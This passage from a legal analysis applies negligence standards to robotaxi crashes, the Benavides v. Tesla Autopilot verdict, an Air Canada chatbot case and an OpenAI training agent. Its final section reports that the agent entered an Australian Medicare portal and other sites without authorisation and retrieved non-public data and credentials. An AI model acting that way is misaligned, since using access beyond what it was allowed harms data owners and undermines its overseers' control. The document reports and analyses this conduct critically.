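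It had enough information to do that. Its sensors were tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the impact their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. Exponent listed this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the car kept accelerating towards the woman for the 2.6 seconds she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep that person safe, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken this law. She did leave the lane in time, as the car had predicted, but the extra speed left it less time to deal with anything unexpected.

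Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Glare or the pillar beside the windscreen might have kept the driver from noticing the Nissan hit her. A driver who did notice would typically need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop.

Adding those figures overstates the time a driver needed, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point. The sum is at least 3.1 seconds, more than the 2.9 available, but by Exponent's stopping calculation, a driver who braked within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's collision would have missed her (2.9 − 0.78 = 2.12). The quickest drivers in Exponent's range could just have braked in time, but most could not.

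The same calculation is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement in its summary that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. A computer that braked within half a second of that collision would have had more than a second and a half to spare. Under the superior-skill rule, a court could ask why the car didn't brake that soon when its sensors had recorded the collision.

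Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing what it compares the car with. When the car accelerates towards the woman, Exponent compares it with a highly capable robot that can rely on its predictions. When the car fails to foresee the Nissan's collision, Exponent compares it with an immature robot that can't be expected to foresee it. When the car brakes too late, Exponent compares it with a human, who would have braked even later. Jagged capability makes this easy, because some comparison will excuse nearly any mistake. A court could prevent it by choosing the comparison before looking at the car's performance.

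### Why the car moved again

The car moved off a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Just before the collision, its lidar sensors (which measure distance with lasers) detected only the woman's raised leg, and its collision software classified the impact as a hit to the side of the car. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal collision with a person, but it was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but its software did not register this because of an error in its map.

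One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time. The car stopped only because its wheel speeds no longer matched, which the software treated as a fault.

Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. The car would therefore fail the Computer Driver test when it moved again, whatever a court decided about the first impact.

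Cruise could reply that pulling over is usually sensible, because a stationary car may cause another crash, and that people had criticised its robotaxis for blocking traffic. But remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging her. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. A few seconds' delay would have mattered very little compared with the risk of driving over someone.

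### The consequences for Cruise

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company soon paused its driving nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to fix their software. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

Much of this was a response to how Cruise behaved after the crash. The DMV accused the company of not disclosing the dragging when they met the next day. A law firm that Cruise hired found that more than 100 employees knew about it by then. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, staff played or tried to play the full video for officials, but internet problems interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that the employees meant to mislead anyone. Koopman thinks this failure to communicate,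 more than the crash, eventually shut down Cruise's operations. Cruise's collapse is therefore weak evidence of how regulators would have treated the driving alone.

### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, has published preliminary findings on the second collision. At about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car that had just dropped off its passenger in front of an elementary school turned, empty, into a side street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between that car and the large SUV ahead of it.

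The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but the car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier.

The accounts differ in places. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB, which had video, describes it as stopped in the queue. WRGA News (2026) reports that police called the incident a "non-injury collision" and said the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard.

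Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also said that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph.

NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the collision. The agency is asking whether the car showed "appropriate caution" close to a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It has not announced a conclusion, and by September 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

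### Simulating an attentive driver

Waymo simulates how a human driver would have responded, since the collision can't be rerun with one. In its post about Santa Monica, Waymo doesn't name the model it used, but it was probably NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. Waymo (2022) introduced NIEON in two papers, one on how long people take to respond to a hazard and the other on whether they avoid a crash.

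Waymo's Trent Victor explained in a presentation that the company fitted the simulated driver's response times to data from unimpaired people who had their eyes on the road. The response depends on surprise, meaning how far events depart from what a driver would expect. When the other road user does something unexpected, the simulated driver takes as long to respond as a human would, then tries to avoid the collision. The simulation records whether they collide and at what speed.

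Waymo tested the NIEON model on reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. According to The Robot Report, NIEON prevented 62% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's own driving software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

NIEON is a demanding benchmark because real drivers sometimes look away. But the test replayed crashes that humans had got into, so it provides little evidence about mistakes that only software would make. Such crashes probably wouldn't include a driver who stops on top of someone and then pulls over.

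In June 2026 Waymo announced a newer model called ReD, short for Reference Driver. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo and the others at Delft University of Technology.

The simulated driver estimates the distance to another vehicle from how large the vehicle looks and how quickly it appears to grow. A vehicle of width w at a distance d takes up an angle of roughly w ÷ d, and if the gap is closing at speed v, the angle grows at roughly w × v ÷ d². At a third of the distance, the angle therefore grows nine times as fast. The driver can't detect growth below a certain threshold, so it may not notice at first that a distant vehicle is braking.

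The model then generates many possible paths for the other vehicle. It favours those that obey the rules of the road until the vehicle starts to break them. If these predictions make the simulated driver's current plan look bad, surprise builds up until the driver looks for a new plan. The driver considers only a limited number of plans and weighs the risk of a collision against harsh braking, leaving the lane and losing speed. Moving a foot between the pedals takes the driver 0.2 seconds.

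In one simulation, the vehicle in front suddenly braked. The driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to decide on a new plan and 0.2 to move its foot, so it began to slow down after 1.4 seconds.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a vehicle braking in front and an oncoming vehicle crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested the same settings in a third, a vehicle turning into the driver's path at an intersection. Overall, the model's response times and choice of manoeuvre were close to people's.

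The model also reproduced some human failures. Most people in a driving simulator crashed when an oncoming vehicle steered straight at them, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. Increasing the number of plans it evaluated tenfold cut that to 52%. But when the oncoming vehicle came only partly into their lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

All three situations involved other vehicles, not pedestrians, so they provide little direct evidence about a child emerging from a line of cars.

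### The speed before the child appeared

Koopman's main criticism of models like NIEON, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), is that they start too late. He accepts that they are useful for measuring how a driver responds to a child who has become visible, but says they don't assess whether the driver should already have been more careful. He considers a child appearing from between cars outside a school to be an ordinary event at dropoff.

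Waymo's figures can be used to estimate how much approach speed matters. Suppose the car and the simulated human braked equally hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, like the delivery van. To hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6, the human must have started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car. If the car took 0.5 seconds to react, the human took 0.8. If the same human had approached at 12 mph instead of 17, they would have stopped about a metre short of her.

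The Waymo car would have stopped in time if it had been going slightly slower. Steady braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The car braked from 17 mph to 6, and 17² − 6² = 253, which is about 15.9². A car going 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, would therefore have stopped before reaching her if it had braked just as hard from the same place.

This does not prove that 17 mph was careless. It was well below the limit, and nobody could have known exactly where a child would step out. If she had appeared closer, a car doing 15 mph would have hit her too. A court would have to decide what speed was sensible beside a line of cars outside a school. The comparison at 14 mph can't be used to decide that, because it assumes that the human driver was also doing 17.

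Waymo (2026) says ReD can represent anticipation as well as reaction, including how a competent driver avoids conflicts altogether. That would address Koopman's criticism if tests with pedestrians supported it. The published tests mostly measure what drivers do after another vehicle has behaved unexpectedly.

### Whether quick brakes justify a higher speed

A vehicle does not have to slow down earlier than people would just because it can brake sooner. If anything, it has less need to, because it can stop in the same distance from a higher speed. With its half-second reactions, the delivery van can stop from 23 mph in about 13 metres, the distance a careful human needs from 15 mph. The company might therefore let it pass the school at 23 mph.

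But the two are equally safe only if the child appears far enough away. If she runs out 8 metres ahead, the human hits her at 15 mph, before starting to brake. The van starts braking before it reaches her but still hits her at about 18 mph. If it had been driving at 15 mph, it would have missed her. Driving faster because the van reacts quickly saves the company time but gives up some of the protection those reactions could give the child.

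A vehicle might also have to slow down before a person would because it has more information. The Cruise car had tracked the woman for over half a minute, and the Waymo car had just let someone out at the school gate. A careful human without that information might reasonably drive on, but a vehicle that has it should use it. A vehicle that is bad at predicting what pedestrians will do may also have to slow down earlier than a person would, as the delivery van would near parked vans.

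### One act or the whole episode

Judges have also had trouble choosing which moment to assess when the driver is human. In *Imbree*, they disagreed about which of the 16-year-old driver's manoeuvres was careless. The manoeuvres could be treated as separate acts or as one panicked attempt to avoid an obstacle.

The main argument for judging each act separately is that good conduct does not undo the harm that bad conduct causes. A driver who brakes perfectly, hits someone through no fault of their own and then drives over them cannot use the good braking as a defense to a claim for driving over the person. Cruise's car could have driven properly until it stopped and still have driven carelessly a twentieth of a second later.

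Judging each act separately also helps a court match the damages to the fault. Suppose doctors attribute $1 million of a woman's losses to a Nissan that hit her, $1 million to a robotaxi's first impact and $4 million to the dragging. If only the dragging was careless, the robotaxi company owes $4 million. A court that judged the episode as a whole might find the company one third to blame for the $6 million and order it to pay $2 million. If the Nissan's driver was never found, the woman could struggle to recover the other $4 million. Judging each act separately works only if doctors can separate the injuries, which is often difficult after several impacts in a few seconds.

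The argument for judging the whole episode is that a single moment can mislead. A court would see only excellent braking if it looked just at the last second in Santa Monica, and it would miss the human who caused the first collision if it looked just at the dragging in San Francisco. For this reason, a commentary from Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford Law School, objects to the summary "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", though it accepts that the automated system clearly failed.

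Courts also make allowances for people who have to act in a sudden emergency they did not create. A driver who swerves the wrong way to avoid a falling branch may not be negligent, even though a calmer decision would have been better. The court also has to consider what caused the emergency. A driver who was speeding past a school can't rely on an emergency that a slower driver would have avoided.

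The allowance is harder to justify for software. It exists because people panic and have no time to think, but Cruise's engineers had decided long before that evening what the car would do after a side impact. They could have considered, without any pressure, what might happen if the car misjudged where it had been hit.

A court can consider the whole episode without letting good driving at one moment excuse carelessness at another. It can start at the earliest point where a careful driver would have acted differently, judge each later decision on the information then available, and ask what harm each careless decision caused. In Santa Monica, it would judge the approach to the queue as well as the braking. If the approach was careless, Waymo would be liable despite the excellent braking. Waymo would still benefit from the braking, because a child hit at 6 mph will usually have lighter injuries,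 and so a smaller claim, than one hit at 14 mph.

The same method helps assess the victim's own share of the blame. The woman in San Francisco crossed against the signal, which could reduce her damages for the collisions that followed, but she did not cause the car to start moving again. The girl in Santa Monica crossed outside the crosswalk, and a court would compare her with other nine-year-olds, who sometimes run across the road when late for school.

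## The jury verdict in Benavides v. Tesla (2025)

Unlike the Cruise and Waymo cars, most cars that can steer themselves still have a human driver, who is supposed to watch the road and step in when the software makes a mistake. If both fail, a court has to divide the blame. A federal jury in Miami did this in August 2025, in a case over a Tesla that crashed in Key Largo, Florida, while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

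### The crash

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-junction. Autopilot was steering and limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it.

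McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. If he had looked up, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, 11 seconds before reaching it at that speed.

The car had more information than McGee did. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound a warning. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed a visual alert.

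The two sides disagreed about how much of Autopilot was still working by then. Pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control, but the car kept steering itself. The display had shown McGee a warning that cruise control would not brake 66 seconds before the crash.

In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. Tesla calls each lockout a "strikeout". He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have led to another.

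### What the jury decided

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo made four claims against Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before the trial, as WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* notes. The remaining claims were that Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and had failed to warn drivers adequately.

The plaintiffs' experts identified three design defects: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to check that they were paying attention, and did not make the car brake for hazards outside its lane. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet McGee could activate it on Card Sound Road.

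Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the manufacturer made the product. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented this crash, and that none had all the features the experts wanted. But the plaintiffs needed only one defect that helped cause the crash, and they pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise was already restricted to its operating domain. Tesla has a better argument about braking. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

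On the warnings, Tesla argued that every driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that this danger was not obvious enough for her to keep the question from the jury. McGee had testified that he knew he was responsible for the car and that it would not stop at signs, but also that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

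The jury found Tesla liable and assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) lists the total losses the jury assessed, and CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* lists the amounts Tesla has to pay.

| | Loss | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
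| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total | $129 million | $242.57 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet.

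The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the verdict. To award them, the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, and Tesla says the evidence there was materially identical.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla in the appeal, argues that punitive damages are unavailable because Autopilot met industry standards, Tesla took steps to make it safer, and someone else was mainly to blame. The last reason is weak in a case like this. If a system is defective because it makes drivers careless, almost every crash the defect causes will involve a careless driver.

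Even if Tesla has to pay punitive damages, it may not have to pay the full $200 million. According to Michigan Public (2025), the two sides agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla says this means three times its own share, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The plaintiffs say it means three times the whole $129 million, which would leave the award unchanged. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $85 million. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

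### Judging the product or the driving

The jury judged McGee as a driver and Autopilot as a product that came with warnings. When it considered punitive damages, it also had to judge Tesla's own conduct, but it never had to decide whether the software drove carelessly.

That would have been the main question under Widen and Koopman's Computer Driver test. An attentive person who saw a stop sign and a parked car ahead would not have driven into the car, so Autopilot would fail the test, even if other cars in 2019 were no better. But Tesla would deny that Autopilot was the driver. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and the industry's classification makes the human responsible for a car with this level of automation. If the jury accepted that, the claim about Autopilot's driving would fail.

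Product liability let the plaintiffs avoid this argument, because a driver-assistance system can be defective even if the human is legally the driver. It also let the jury consider faults that a comparison with a human driver might miss. Tesla let Autopilot run on Card Sound Road and let McGee turn it back on after each strikeout. These were decisions about where people could use the system and how closely they had to supervise it, rather than driving errors. Such decisions are especially important for an agent with jagged capability, since the safest response to a weakness may be to keep the agent away from the task.

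This approach has drawbacks. The plaintiffs needed experts on how Autopilot worked and how people use it, and the trial came more than four years after the first lawsuit. The verdict also gives other developers little guidance on how well their software has to drive. It doesn't show which defect mattered most, and Tesla argues that it should get a new trial if any of the theories the jury considered was unsound.

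### A supervisor who stops watching

A human supervisor could in principle make up for software's uneven ability by doing what it does badly, but people are bad at watching a system that rarely needs them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves the operator to monitor a process for rare failures and to take over at the worst moment, when they are out of practice.

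A better system can therefore be more dangerous. Suppose a car's software makes a serious mistake every 100 miles, and its nervous driver catches 99% of them. The driver misses one mistake every 10,000 miles. An upgrade then cuts the mistakes to one every 1,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 80%. Now the driver misses one every 5,000 miles, twice as often as before. The driver would have to catch at least 90% of the mistakes for the upgraded car to be as safe as the old one.

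Jagged capability makes this worse because the driver doesn't know when to pay attention. A person who can hold a lane perfectly for an hour can also see a parked car, so it is natural to assume that Autopilot can too, and McGee thought it would stop for one.

Researchers have observed this loss of attention in real driving. Reagan and colleagues (2021), at the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied 20 volunteers for a month. Half of them drove a Volvo with a system that could keep it in its lane. By the end of the month, those drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the system, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

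In 2024 Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the IIHS reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The drivers covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, roughly one every three miles. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated. Mueller concluded that the reminders changed drivers' behavior, but that making drivers more attentive would require better safeguards. Both samples were small, and neither study measured whether the drivers crashed more often.

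Regulators reached a similar view of Autopilot after investigating crashes. NHTSA found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, while its ease of use and strong control of the car encouraged them to trust it. Tesla later recalled its cars to improve the safeguards, but NHTSA opened another investigation after 20 more crashes.

None of this proves that Autopilot distracted McGee. People pick up phones in ordinary cars too, and drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, admitted that it was speculative to say whether he would have used his phone without Autopilot. She also knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

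McGee's own record is better evidence. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other expert, thought Tesla should have disabled the steering feature for a week after three strikeouts. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, so he would have spent much of that time without it. He might still have dropped his phone on Card Sound Road, but he would have known that nothing else was steering the car. Tesla replies that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. That is a good reason to sell the feature, but it hardly supports giving it back to a driver who has just lost it for not paying attention.

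### Ten seconds to take over

Widen and Koopman's proposed law would give a person at least ten seconds after the car prompts them to take over before a court could blame them for not preventing a crash. Otherwise, a manufacturer could escape liability by having its software return control to the person just before every collision.

People often react in less than ten seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to resume control. But the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, depending on factors such as how urgent the situation was and whether the driver was holding a phone. Most of the drivers were in simulators, where they may have expected something to happen. A driver may also grab the wheel before working out what is wrong.

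Applied to Benavides, the rule would stop Tesla from blaming McGee for failing to respond to the alert that came 1.65 seconds before the crash. The car was then traveling at 62 mph, about 150 feet from the Tahoe. Even if he had braked instantly, he would have needed about 180 feet to stop, assuming the car braked as well as the delivery van.

Tesla could answer that the relevant warning was the message 66 seconds before the crash, so the ten seconds had long since run out. But that message was only a warning that the cruise control would not brake, and the car continued to steer. A company should have to tell drivers when it wants them to take over completely.

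The rule would not excuse the rest of what McGee did. It makes most sense for a car that lets the driver look away until it signals the driver to take over, but Autopilot required McGee to watch the road the whole time. He was already speeding and looking at the floor when the last alert appeared. Koopman and Widen object to blaming supervisors for failures they could not realistically prevent, but McGee could have prevented this one by looking up at any time in the first several seconds after the junction came into view.

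The car would also have had trouble giving a ten-second warning. At 62 mph, a car travels about 910 feet in ten seconds, but according to Tesla's manual, the collision-warning system monitored only up to 525 feet ahead. A warning at 525 feet could still have helped by giving McGee nearly four seconds to look up and start braking. To warn him ten seconds ahead, the car would have needed a map showing where the road ended.

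The same calculation could help a developer decide when to rely on human supervision. If the software can detect a difficult task well in advance, as a car can with a junction on a map, it can hand over to the human in time. If it detects the difficulty only two seconds before a crash, the human is a poor backup, and the developer should keep the software away from the task or make it slow down.

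### How people divide the blame

Before any jury had held Tesla liable for an Autopilot death, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) tested how ordinary people might divide the blame. Participants considered imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

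In some of the stories, the main driver would have avoided the pedestrian, but the second driver wrongly took over. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, whether human or machine. In other stories, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automated cars, and suggested that federal law might have to set the standards instead.

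*Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) reports four later experiments that complicate this. The 1,045 participants read about crashes caused by either the automation or the human in a partly automated car. They judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it, and thought the victim should receive more compensation. People may therefore be hard on a machine that fails alone but more forgiving when a careless human is also to blame.

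*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers et al., 2022) tested whether people blame drivers less when supervising is difficult. Participants recognised that automation made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash but still blamed the driver most. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) examined uneven ability more directly. People blamed both humans and automated cars less when a situation was difficult, but they blamed the automated car more than the human overall, even though some situations are harder for a machine.

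The Miami jury assigned McGee 67% of the blame, which fits Awad's finding that people mainly blame the human when both the human and the machine fail. The verdict isn't strong evidence for that finding, because McGee was speeding, had ignored many warnings and had admitted that he wasn't looking. The jurors also heard days of evidence about Autopilot's design and Tesla's publicity, while participants in the experiments read short stories. Testing the finding properly would require seeing whether another jury blamed Tesla more for the same crash if the driver had been attentive but had no time to react.

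The punitive damages are harder to reconcile with the worry about lenient juries. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) argues that the verdict should warn Tesla that blaming the driver may not work. The jury blamed the driver for two thirds of the harm but ordered Tesla to pay almost twice the victims' entire assessed loss. The experiments mostly measured blame, not how much people would make a company pay as punishment.

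If an appeals court removes the punitive damages, Tesla will owe $42.57 million for a crash that caused $129 million of harm. Hanson Bridgett points out that a fully driverless truck would have no human to bear two thirds of the fault, so its maker could owe the whole amount. A company could therefore reduce its liability by keeping a person in the driver's seat, even if it knew the person would probably not be watching.

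## AI agents outside driving: an airline chatbot and a health data breach

A company whose software works alone has no driver to share the blame, but it may try to blame the customer or the software itself. Air Canada tried both in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal over a chatbot's wrong answer. A more serious incident began in June 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was training entered an Australian government health portal without permission. The incident does not appear to have reached a court, but it raises harder questions about the standard of care.

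### A refund that didn't exist

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline charges less when a passenger travels because of a death in the immediate family. According to the website's chatbot, someone who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for a partial refund on 17 November.

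Air Canada refused because its policy did not cover requests made after travel. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the reply linked to a page with the correct rule.

The tribunal treated this as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The relationship between a business and its customer was enough to create the duty, even though the loss was purely financial. The standard of care required the airline to "take reasonable care to ensure their representations are accurate and not misleading".

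Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". A chatbot is part of a company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on the site.

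The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees. (It made two slips in adding up the fares. Its own figures come to $670.88.)

### What counts as care over a chatbot

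The tribunal applied a test of reasonable care without examining what the airline had done to check its chatbot. Air Canada had provided no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or how anyone had tested it. The tribunal found a breach because the chatbot's answer was wrong and the airline had no good explanation, which is close to strict liability.

Suppose the airline had tested the chatbot with 500 questions about bereavement fares, and every answer had matched the airline's policy. Under the standard the tribunal stated, that testing might have counted as reasonable care, and Moffatt might have lost. But the tribunal also held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, and under that rule Moffatt should still have won.

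Comparing the chatbot with a person gives a simpler answer. A competent ticket clerk would know whether the airline gives refunds after a trip, or would ask a colleague. Like the wrong date in the photographer's letter, the chatbot's mistake would be careless even for someone with no special skill.

Other courts don't have to follow the decision. The tribunal decided the case from written submissions, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In a message to an academic mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may well have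 been an older kind that chooses from prepared answers, which would make the step smaller than it looks.

Courts can also deal with a chatbot's mistakes without deciding how careful the chatbot had to be. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses two examples. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and for then defending the brief. The judge assessed the lawyers' conduct, not ChatGPT's. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a companion chatbot and a teenager's suicide. In May 2025, a Florida judge ruled on whether the claims could go ahead, not on whether the company had taken enough care. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) cites *Garcia* as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat AI systems as products.

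### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's account. OpenAI gave the model research questions like those a user might ask, and expected it to answer from published statistics. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

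The agent had trouble finding the figure. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then turned to Services Australia's portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent found a way in, looked through internal files and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

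The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Some experts doubted that "hack" was the right word. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the site's own code, judging by archived copies, may have directed visitors to the data without requiring a login.

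Three days after that report came out, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) accepted that the company's models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. If the portal was badly set up, the agent's feat was less impressive and a court might reduce any damages for contributory negligence, but that would not show that OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

### The delay

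OpenAI found the breach only after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It then reviewed its earlier training and testing and discovered activity affecting four Australian public bodies. Information Age reconstructed what happened next from documents released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
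| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company said it had waited because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email was incomplete despite the wait. It reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but the company's later statement listed credentials among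 the things the agent had retrieved.

The government set up a task force and ordered its agencies to conduct a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. Parliament held an inquiry. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI also promised money for Australia's cyber defences. A court would not have to treat any of this as proof of negligence.

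A court would probably consider the 54 days before OpenAI knew about the activity separately from the 29 days after. For the earlier period, it would ask whether OpenAI should have been watching its agents more closely. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. That shows such monitoring is possible, but not that it was reasonable to require it in June.

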